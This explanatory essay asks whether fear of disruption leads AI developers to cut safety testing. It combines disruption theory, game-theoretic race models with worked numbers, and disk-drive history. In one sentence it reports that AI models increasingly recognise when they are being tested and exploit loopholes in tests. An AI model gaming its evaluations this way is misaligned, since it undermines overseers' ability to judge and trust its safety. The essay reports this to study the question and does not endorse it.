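# Does fear of being disrupted make AI developers cut safety corners?

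## What it means to fear disruption and to cut a safety corner

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google. They test their models for dangers, publish some of the results, and have written policies on what they will do if the dangers grow. They also compete hard for customers. A common claim is that they rush and cut corners on safety because they fear that a rival will overtake them or destroy their business.

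People inside the industry make a version of this claim. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They describe each company as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (full text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that such pressure favours whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

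These people know the companies well, but they also have some reason to prefer this explanation, since pressure from a rival is easier to admit than greed or carelessness. Their statement is about the pace of research, and they don't name any test that anyone skipped.

If fear of disruption drives the cuts, a company's good intentions will not prevent them. Managers who would like another month of testing will release anyway, because they expect a less careful rival to take their customers during that month. More conscientious managers would face the same choice, so a remedy would have to bind the rivals as well. If the managers' own ambition drives the cuts, a company could stop making them at any time, whatever its rivals do. Amodei (2026) thinks the pressure is strong but resistible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that a responsible company can raise its rivals' standards,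 because recruits prefer it and the others then copy its practices. He wrote that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he is describing his own company.

### Two senses of disruption

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced the theory of disruption in 1995. In his strict sense, disruption is a process in which a newcomer's simpler, cheaper product improves until it displaces established firms. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) sets out the steps. An established firm, the incumbent, keeps improving its product for its most demanding and profitable customers, until the product exceeds what many other people need. A firm new to the market, the entrant, starts with buyers the incumbent overlooks. These are customers who will accept a plainer product, often at a lower price, or people who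 previously bought nothing. Most of the incumbent's customers think the new product is inferior, and the incumbent sees little profit in that part of the market, so it does little to compete. The entrant's product then improves, and mainstream customers switch to it.

Netflix is their example. When it started in 1997 it sent DVDs by post, and customers waited days for them. This was no use to people who rented new releases on impulse from Blockbuster, then the big chain of video shops, and Blockbuster ignored it. Once Netflix could stream films over the internet, it offered those same people a wider choice at a low price, and Blockbuster collapsed. (Such complete disruptions may be rare, to judge by the few statistical tests that MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* mentions.)

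Christensen calls the ordinary kind of progress sustaining innovation, which means making a better product for existing customers, such as a razor with a fifth blade. When entrants attack with a sustaining innovation rather than a disruptive one, incumbents accelerate their own innovations to defend their business, according to Christensen and colleagues. The same technology may be sustaining for one firm and disruptive for another. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the internet, which helped catalogue retailers do what they were already doing but threatened shops that could not use it to lower their costs.

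Most people, including AI executives, use "disruption" more loosely than Christensen did, to mean any loss of a firm's position to a rival's new technology. Christensen disliked this usage, but it describes something real. Uber doesn't meet his definition because it began by offering a better service to people who already took taxis. Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption* pointed out that taxi firms still lost riders and that the value of their medallions, the licences to run a cab, plummeted. Medallion owners had as much to fear as if Uber had met Christensen's definition.

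ChatGPT's challenge to Google Search partly fits the strict sense of disruption. In December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, Fortune (2022) judged that it could not beat Google at search but that some users might prefer its simple, uncluttered answers. Disruption begins this way, with a worse product that appeals for a different reason. The following month, the analyst Ben Thompson described the threat to Google's business in Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five*. Google earns its money when users click on advertisements in a page of results, and a single direct answer leaves no obvious place for one. Google therefore had a reason to hold back a technology that it had done much to invent.

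In other respects, ChatGPT fits disruption theory less well. Horn (2024), in *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?*, considered Google the large technology firm most at risk and gave four tests for a disruptive business. It must (1) start by serving people who have no existing product or more product than they need; (2) be worse by the old measures; (3) be simpler, more convenient or cheaper, and able to improve without taking on the incumbent's costs; and (4) not alarm the incumbent. ChatGPT passed the second test in 2022 and arguably the third. It is doubtful that it passed the first, since search was already free and almost everyone online used it. Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, attributes some of ChatGPT's growth to countries with weak health and education systems, but people there lacked doctors or teachers, not search engines.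 ChatGPT clearly failed the fourth test, because it alarmed Google's managers within weeks.

The displacement has not happened so far either. Search revenue is still growing, though its growth slowed from 19% to 17% to 12% over the first three quarters of 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*. Part of the slowdown is the kind Thompson foresaw, since AI Mode, Google's own conversational search, brings in less money, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*. But people have not stopped using Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, claimed the strongest growth in search queries for five years, as Kanchwala noted in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

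When one AI laboratory overtakes another, it disrupts it only in the loose sense, because the winner sells a better model to much the same customers in much the same way. Anthony observes that the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic are neither novel nor hard for the large technology firms to follow, whereas an unusual business model normally keeps an incumbent from responding to a disrupter. A laboratory that falls behind has lost to a sustaining innovation, though it may still go out of business.

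In Christensen's theory, incumbents such as Blockbuster are in danger because they do not become afraid in time. In the theory's other case, a rival attacks head-on and the frightened incumbent speeds up. The claim about AI safety is therefore mostly about disruption in the loose sense, and it requires threat perception, which is managers' belief that a change outside the firm will bring a loss they may be unable to control. Managers can hold that belief whether or not the technology is disruptive, and whether or not the loss ever comes.

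### Safety steps and cut corners

A safety step is a test, review, safeguard, publication or waiting period meant to reduce harm, before or after people start using a system. A company cuts a corner when it shortens, skips, overrules or rewrites a safety step that it had treated as needed.

A company can cut a safety corner in several ways. It can shorten a test, for example by allowing one week instead of the planned four to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can overrule a review, as when the chief executive releases a model after an internal safety board votes against it. It can put a model on sale without the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, or publish the card only weeks later. It can also loosen a rule. For example, a company that promised not to train any model above some level of ability until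 certain protections existed might rewrite the promise as it approaches that level.

The definition includes the words "had itself treated as needed" because outsiders disagree about how much testing is enough, and a company's own plans and promises give a firmer baseline. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such arrangements remain voluntary. The drawback of this baseline is that a company that never promised anything has no corner to cut, however dangerous its products, while one that promised a lot and kept most of it will look bad. A count of cut corners is therefore a poor way to rank companies by safety.

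A faster release is also not necessarily a less safe one. If a company doubles its testing staff, or has software run the tests overnight, it may finish a month's testing in a week and lose nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it. A company that still tests for four weeks may therefore learn less than it used to, and release a riskier model without having cut anything. To judge whether a company cut a safety corner, one has to know more than the dates, including what the testers did in the time and whether the company dropped anything it would otherwise have done.

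### From a rival's move to a lost safety step

The everyday claim that fear of disruption makes AI developers cut safety corners links four events. A rival acts, for instance by launching a product. The company's leaders see this as a threat, so the company speeds up its work and, as a result, drops a safety step.

A competitive threat does not always lead a company to cut safety corners. Its leaders may not think the threat needs a response, as happened at Blockbuster, or they may respond by spending money. In mid-2025, after a disappointing release of its Llama 4 model, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally approached hundreds of AI researchers and entrepreneurs and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. Meta was evidently alarmed, but it had also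 delayed its next flagship model, and nothing in the episode shows that it skipped a safety step.

Thompson concluded from the "speed and desperation" of the hiring that AI threatened Meta's core business more than he had realised. This is a sensible guess about Meta, but using the same inference to test whether fear causes haste would be circular, because it already treats the haste as evidence of the fear.

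Even when all four events occur in order, something other than the threat may have caused the cut, such as ambition. Amodei writes that he feels the urgency of AI's medical benefits personally, because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Somebody with that conviction might hurry even without competitors. Investors can also demand speed. Abu-Fadel reported an 8% fall in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, because Search was growing more slowly, in a quarter when, according to Kanchwala, Alphabet's total revenue rose 25%. Pressure from investors is hard to separate from the threat of disruption, because investors often grow impatient when a rival appears.

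The company may also have dropped a test because a cheaper or automated one does the same job, in which case it has lost little or nothing. Or its leaders may sincerely have judged the risk to be low. Amodei says the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone to a significant degree, or to teach researchers much about how to control stronger ones. He wrote this three years later, as the head of a company that had kept building AI. But a manager who really held that view in 2023 would have seen little point in waiting, whatever competitors were doing.

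The most troublesome alternative is that the threat served as an excuse. Christensen and colleagues complain that people invoke disruption to support whatever they already want to do. A manager who has decided to launch can always point to a rival, and the resulting memo will read just like one from a manager who is truly afraid. Fear also differs from temptation, in which a developer cuts safety because it benefits from doing so even if its rival does not cut safety, rather than because it expects the rival to.

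### Four questions for each company

Sorting these explanations out takes evidence of several kinds, and the same four questions apply to every company.

1. Do dated records show that leaders saw a threat? Emails, internal memos, sworn testimony and securities filings count for most if they come from before the safety step changed. Recollections are weaker, because by then everyone knows how the story ended.

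2. Which safety step changed? General haste is not enough. Bloomberg Businessweek described how senior safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that without the right safeguards the model might help people to make bioweapons, while competitors were rushing out models of their own. Pressure and a safety worry arrived together. A cut corner would require more: a particular test or safeguard that Anthropic thought necessary and then went without.

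3. What links the two? The best evidence is a contemporary record in which the person who made the cut gives the rival as the reason, or a deadline that managers moved to match a rival's launch. Closeness in time is suggestive, but in an industry where some competitor releases a model every few weeks, nearly every decision falls close to a rival's move.

4. Is there a comparison? It might be the same firm before the threat appeared, or a similar firm with less to lose. Microsoft is useful in this way, because it earned only about 6% of its revenue from search, as The Conversation noted after ChatGPT's release. If Google cut corners and Microsoft did not, fear of losing the search business becomes a more plausible cause. If both did, Microsoft must have had some other motive, and Google may have shared it.

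The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer because no one can rerun a product launch without the rival. If there is no comparison at all, good answers to the other three questions can show that leaders blamed a competitor for the loss of a safety step, but not whether those leaders would have kept the step if they had faced less competition.

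## Why a company that prefers safety may still cut it: models of the race

Economists have written models in which they can easily add a competitor, remove it or change what it stands to win, and then work out what a profit-seeking company would do. These models show whether the common claim is coherent, meaning whether managers who would rather test properly might still not do so, though they don't establish what any actual company did. They also separate two motives that look the same from outside.

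### Two firms and one test

In an example with invented numbers, two firms are about to release similar AI systems. Each must choose between full and brief testing without knowing the other's choice. One firm will win a market worth 100. If both test for the same time, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one tests briefly, it reaches customers sooner and has an 80% chance of winning. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 2% after full testing and 10% after brief testing. A disaster costs each firm an amount D, whichever firm caused it, perhaps because the public turns against the whole industry.

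A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of a disaster times D. With D = 200, if both firms test fully, each gets 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 46. If both test briefly, each gets 50 − 0.10 × 200 = 30. If only one tests briefly, the chance of a disaster is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 8.4%, which lowers each firm's payoff by 16.8. The brief tester then gets 80 − 16.8 = 63.2 and the full tester gets 20 − 16.8 = 3.2. The right-hand column shows the same calculations with D = 600.

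| | D = 200 | D = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 46 each | 38 each |
| Both test briefly | 30 each | −10 each |
| Only one tests briefly: payoff to the brief tester | 63.2 | 29.6 |
| Only one tests briefly: payoff to the full tester | 3.2 | −30.4 |

With D = 200, both firms do better if both test fully (46 each) than if both test briefly (30 each). But each firm does better by testing briefly, whatever its rival does. It gets 63.2 instead of 46 if the rival tests fully, and 30 instead of 3.2 if the rival tests briefly. Both therefore test briefly and get 30 each. Game theorists call this kind of temptation a prisoner's dilemma.

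With D = 600, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival tests fully, full testing is better than brief testing by 8.4 (38 versus 29.6). If the rival tests briefly, full testing is worse by 20.4 (−30.4 versus −10). If p is the probability that the rival tests fully, full testing is the better choice when 8.4p is at least 20.4(1 − p), or when p is at least 20.4/28.8, about 71%. A manager who is only 60% sure that the rival will test fully will therefore cut the test, even though both managers prefer that both test fully and neither would gain by cutting alone. The manager cuts out of fear that the rival will cut, in what textbooks call a stag hunt.

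When the cost of a disaster, D, is below about 469, a firm is tempted to cut testing even if it is sure its rival will test fully. Between about 469 and 1,875, it cuts testing only if it fears that its rival will. As D rises within this range, the firm needs less confidence in its rival to choose full testing. At D = 1,000, it needs to believe there is at least a 29% chance that the rival will test fully. Above 1,875, full testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

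A firm with no rival would test fully in both cases, since it wins anyway (96 against 80 when D = 200, and 88 against 40 when D = 600). So if companies with fewer competitors test more, that would be evidence that competition matters, but it would not show whether fear or temptation makes the others test less.

### What a promise can do

Suppose one firm promises to test fully and the other believes it. With D = 600, the second firm now expects a payoff of 38 from testing fully and 29.6 from testing briefly, so it tests fully. The first firm then faces the same payoffs, so it has no reason to break its promise, even without enforcement.

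With D = 200, a promise to test fully does not help, even if the other firm believes it. That firm would get 46 by testing fully and 63.2 by testing briefly, so it tests briefly, and the firm that promised would do the same if it could. Getting both firms to test fully requires changing the payoffs. A fine of more than 17.2 for brief testing removes the gain from being the only firm to cut. The remaining reason to cut is fear that the rival will, which a believed promise can remove. A fine of more than 26.8 makes full testing the better choice even against a rival that cuts.

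People who say that AI developers cannot stop often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which someone worse will build the technology if they don't. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the label because in a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a similar objection about states. It argues that advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work) overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Neither argument settles which game companies are in. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 refers to "competitive pressure", which could exist whether or not companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

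Companies release models repeatedly, which can deter a firm from cutting testing even when it would gain from doing so in a single round. Suppose D = 200 and each firm tests fully until it sees the other cut testing, then tests only briefly in every later round. A firm that cuts testing gains 17.2 once and loses 16 in each later round, so it does better to keep testing fully if it values each round at least 52% as much as the previous one. This assumes that a disaster doesn't end the game and that the firms can see each other's testing.

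*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to a full race, while safety research slowly raises the level of capability that is safe. In one equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm gains by changing alone), equally advanced firms pause if they are only slightly past the safe level but keep racing if they are far past it. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium. Permanent racing can persist even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh, who study the same problem, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

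### How close the rivals are, and how many

Papers on later models often cite the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and another team's success 1 − e, where e is enmity. Fear of disruption would raise e, which is close to 1 for a company that expects a rival's victory to destroy it.

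Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to another team is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its system would now be riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the team chooses total safety.

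"Racing to the Precipice" models teams racing to build AI, each choosing a safety level from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). A team that cuts safety is more likely to win. Suppose that capability and cutting safety matter equally to who wins, that no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and each is half as hostile to the other's victory, the chance falls to zero.

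In this model, temptation drives the first cut to safety. If every team is taking every precaution and μ is below en, a team gains by taking slightly fewer. Armstrong and colleagues then describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others, so fear can drive the later cuts.

They also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, and that teams are safest when they know nothing about them. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a later model about states, qualifies this. It compares public with private knowledge and finds public knowledge safer, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely. Rivals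 compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but drastically cut safety when they discover that they are close.

The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they usually do. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely finishes first out of five.

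Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, went further and found that two rivals are the worst case. Each player in his model decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but the loosest choice anyone makes sets the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players settle at the same level. Their motive is close to pure fear, since no player wants to be the only careful one. Total recklessness is always a possible outcome, and how much better the players can do depends only on the one that most wants to win.

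Even in the best equilibrium, the risk can be large. In Polborn's numerical example, players value victory at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, yet two players accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe and ten accept 2.6%. When the contest is ten times as responsive to an advantage in strength, these figures rise to 42% and 21%. Ten players accept less risk than two because a slight loosening of safety is less likely to decide who wins, while being wiped out is just as bad for each player regardless of how many others are too.

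The next year, Polborn and two co-authors used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. The effect of adding a competitor depends on what the competitor changes. It is risky to infer from any one of these models that merging AI companies, or breaking them up, would make AI safer.

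### Why firms stay in a race they expect to lose by

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect that achieving AGI will leave them worse off. In UChicago Harris's (2026) description of the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Harris is the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work.

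The worked example has this feature too. With D = 600 and both firms testing briefly, each expects −10, but leaving would be slightly worse. The other firm would then win for certain, and even if it tested fully now that it was alone, the firm that left would still face a 2% chance of losing 600, an expected payoff of −12. The firms' combined payoff would rise from −20 to 76 in that case, but all of the gain would go to the firm that stayed.

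Race models offer one explanation for how executives could sincerely warn of catastrophe while building AI. But an executive who only wanted to win the race would behave the same way.

In the model, according to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. A believed promise changed nothing in the temptation case above, but that worked example allows only two lengths of test. Firms that can adjust their speed by degrees may slow a little when a rival does, even if they would never stop. A commitment only has this effect if it is hard to reverse, which matters for the companies' own safety policies. By the same reasoning, firms have a selfish motive to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes some of the pressure to keep pace.

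Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on which side of the critical market size the industry is on. With few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms spend part of them on safety, so a limit on computing power could increase risk.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival's mistake

A decision about testing is often a decision about when to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm's system may be unsafe. A firm can release in the first period, when everyone will learn whether its system is safe, or spend that period on beta testing (a trial before general release) and decide afterwards. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. If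 a system proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

In the simplest version the tests are perfect, so early release teaches a firm nothing that patience would not. Choi and colleagues also assume that early release loses money on average in the first period. The only reason to do it is the head start. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the expected gain from the head start exceeds the expected early loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. This is temptation.
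- If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. This is fear, and the authors call it a race driven by "FOMO", the fear of missing out. The threshold is half because two firms that release together split the market, and with it the early loss.
- If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait.

Suppose the two systems are so alike that both are safe or neither is, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each period and an unsafe one costs 1. A firm that releases early on its own then expects to lose 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the first period. At this level of risk, the firms' choices depend on how much of the market the first mover keeps. If it keeps 80%, its head start is worth 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.135, which exceeds 0.10, so both firms release early. If it keeps 70%, the head start is worth only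 0.09, and each firm releases early only if it fears the other will. If it keeps 60%, the head start is worth 0.045 and both firms wait.

In this model, a race is more likely when firms' systems are similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm can expect to face a competitor later and therefore values its head start more.

When tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect. A rival's release is then the best available test of a firm's own system, so each firm would like the other to go first. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry, meaning that fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profits. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the main distortion changes from racing to waiting for the other firm, and at very high risk neither firm releases early, with or without competition. A delay that lowers the firms'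 profits may still benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would be very harmful to society and the two periods count about equally, the public is best served when neither firm releases early.

The model leaves out spending on safety and treats the two firms as identical. It also assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not of an AI model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on other people's computers.

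### When competition makes firms safer

All of these models reward the firm that takes the risk. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) instead studies a market where accidents raise a firm's costs, and finds that competition can increase spending on safety. In his setup, one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

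An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from the others. The agency gains from this captured business but the industry as a whole does not, so the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a fall in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the industry.

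Tsoy's result is a counterexample to the view that competition always erodes safety, but it doesn't apply easily to frontier developers. They correspond to the provider, which may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully compensate it for the benefit its safety work brings to customers. The result also doesn't mean that more competitors are better, since extra agencies reduce each one's profit and therefore how much each is willing to invest in safety itself. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes "absence of disruption", meaning that access to the provider's model does not let one firm drive the others out, so none of the competing firms has to fear for its survival.

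Tsoy's results differ from those of the race models largely because of different assumptions about who bears the harm, whether customers can tell how safe a product is, and how much being first is worth. Changing these assumptions in the worked example shows how much each one matters.

In the example, both firms pay for a disaster, so a careful firm suffers for its rival's carelessness. If only the firm that caused the disaster paid, full testing would be the best choice, whatever the rival did, once D exceeded about 650 instead of 1,875. Most of the range of D in which fear affects the choice would disappear, because a firm's caution would protect it. In practice, much of the harm falls on neither firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of people whose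 likenesses are used in sexual images without their consent.

Making companies pay more does not fully solve the problem, however. Raising D from 200 to 600 in the original example removes the temptation to cut safety, but each firm may still cut for fear that the other will. Choi and colleagues likewise find that the right level of liability corrects a monopolist's timing but does not by itself stop two competitors from racing.

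Customers can make full testing the better choice if they can tell a well-tested system from a poorly tested one and care about the difference. If a firm that tests briefly while its rival tests fully wins 40% of the time instead of 80%, full testing is better in every case, even if a disaster costs the firms nothing. Tsoy's agencies notice accidents because they pay for them. A business that buys a model to write software would notice if the model deleted files, but would probably never find out that the developer had skipped testing whether it helps people make biological weapons.

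The value of being first has a similarly large effect. When D = 200, the temptation to test briefly disappears if the lone brief tester's chance of winning is 55% instead of 80%. Testing briefly then yields 42.2 against a careful rival, compared with 46 for testing fully, and 30 against a careless one, compared with 32.2. A larger prize has the opposite effect. If the market is worth 300 instead of 100, a disaster that costs 600 produces temptation instead of fear, because every payoff is three times its value in the original D = 200 case.

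Managers have to act on the lead they expect, which may differ from the actual one. If two firms believe a brief test will win the market 80% of the time, when the true figure is 55%, both will cut their tests and get a payoff of 30 each. If they had known the true figure, they would have tested fully and got 46 each. In this model, exaggerated fears of losing the market can therefore cause the same cuts as accurate ones, but real people in a laboratory version of such a race may behave differently.

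## Disk drives and Christensen's 77 cases: how often the feared disruption happens

In race models, the threat from a rival is an assumption. Most of the evidence on whether executives are right to feel threatened comes from industries unrelated to AI. Christensen built his theory of disruption on one of them, the computer disk drive industry of the 1970s and 1980s.

### Why established firms were late with smaller drives

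Christensen told the disk drive industry's history in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) and made it the centre of his book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A disk drive stores a computer's data on spinning disks. Manufacturers moved through five sizes of disk, from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. At first a smaller drive held less data than the old kind, so the established firms' best customers, who made large computers, had little use for it. Newcomers sold it to makers of smaller computers, improved it, and later took the established firms' customers as well.

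Earlier scholars had argued that firms fail when their skills become obsolete. Christensen claimed that the established drive makers had the skills to make the new product but failed because they had designed their budgeting to support improvements for existing customers. Projects to build cheap, inferior drives for a small market could not win funding.

The newcomers were faster. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, combined the major firms' records across the four changes of disk size. Only about half of the established firms ever made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank. But every newcomer in this comparison made the new drive, because that is how it entered the industry. The comparison leaves out companies that considered entering and didn't.

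Christensen's chief example was Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives that was slow to move to 3.5-inch ones. In June 2014 the Harvard historian Jill Lepore disputed the example in the *New Yorker*. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her main figures. Seagate's sales doubled to $2.4 billion between 1989 and 1990, and in 1997 it was the largest company in the industry. Most of the newcomers Christensen had celebrated no longer existed.

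An expert on the industry told Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, whose study in MIT Sloan Management Review covered disk drives among many other products, that Seagate did overlook the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead. Lepore's figures do not show that Christensen invented this episode. The same expert said that Seagate and its competitors responded well to most such threats. Seagate's executives would have been right to fear a few bad years, but not the end of the company.

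### When a threatened firm has reason to wait

An established firm may see a new product coming and still have a good reason to delay launching its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm makes a profit of 8 a year from its old drives. A new drive would bring in 10 but reduce the old profit by 6, because some customers would switch. Economists call this loss cannibalisation. The firm would gain only 4 by launching, while a newcomer with no old drives would gain 10.

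If the firm waits and a newcomer launches instead, the newcomer takes the same 6 and the firm is left with 2. If the firm launches first, it keeps the newcomer out and earns 12. The threat of a rival therefore raises the value of launching from 4 to 10. This is the pre-emptive motive, the closest thing in this model to a fear of disruption.

Igami estimated how strongly the two motives and the cost of developing a new drive influenced disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. He used prices and sales to work out how readily buyers replaced old drives with new ones, then used that to calculate how much profit each firm would make against any number of competitors. Next, he found the development costs that best explained when firms launched new drives, entered the industry or left it. Finally, he simulated the industry with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

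The published version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants to cannibalisation. Incumbents were slower to innovate even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt rivals and could develop the new drives more cheaply than entrants.

Much of the delay that looks like complacency in Christensen's history may therefore have been deliberate. But Igami's model cannot fully separate the two, because it assumes that firms look ahead and calculate correctly. In the data, a company that never noticed the smaller drive would look just as late as one that chose to wait.

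A 2002 study by King and Christopher Tucci had already found evidence against complacency. According to *The Myth of 'Disruptive Innovation'* (2015), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, it showed that the disk-drive firms with the most experience in existing markets were more likely to enter new ones. This is compatible with Igami's result, because King and Tucci compared drive makers by experience, whereas Igami compared incumbents with newcomers. Experienced firms may have been more eager to enter new markets than other incumbents, but still slower than firms with no old sales to protect.

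The disk-drive evidence suggests that an established business can make an AI company slower to launch new products, even when a rival threatens it. This effect would be weaker at a lab that has no older business for its AI to replace. Igami's data record when companies shipped new drives, not how carefully they tested them, so a company that launched late could still have been careless.

### Asking experts about 77 cases

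Disk drives are only one industry, and Christensen wrote that no other in business history had changed as fast and as relentlessly. When statistical studies of other industries failed to confirm his theory, he answered that their measures were too blunt and that careful study of individual cases would support it. King and Baatartogtokh followed this suggestion by questioning 79 industry experts about all 77 examples of disruption in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), written with Michael Raynor.

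King (2017) reports in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that 58% of the experts were academics and 18% were others who had written book-length histories. The rest had worked in the industries or analysed them for investors. King and Baatartogtokh promised the experts anonymity and did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

They reduced the theory to four elements. Incumbents are steadily improving their products. The improvements overshoot, meaning that they exceed what customers need. The incumbents are able to respond to the newcomer but fail to do so. Finally, they flounder as a result. To check for these elements, they asked six questions, the first four about the period before the innovation appeared:

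1. Did any firm in the industry have a significant share of the market, such as more than 5%?
2. Were firms in the industry improving in performance?
3. Did the improvement exceed what most customers could absorb?
4. Could the firms have made a simpler, cheaper but still profitable product that would appeal to people who were not yet customers?
5. Did legal or contractual barriers prevent the older companies from developing or adopting the innovation?
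6. Did leading firms flounder because of it?

In phone interviews, King and Baatartogtokh explained that floundering could mean losing significant market share. Their scoring rules were generous to Christensen. An industry met the first element if the answer to either of the first two questions was "yes", so it could meet it because one firm had 6% of the market, even if no firm's product was improving. If experts on the same case disagreed, they counted the element as present.

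| Element | Answers required | Cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | Yes to 1 or 2 | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | Yes to 3 | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | Yes to 4, no to 5 | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered | Yes to 6 | 48 (62%) |
| All four | | 7 (9%) |

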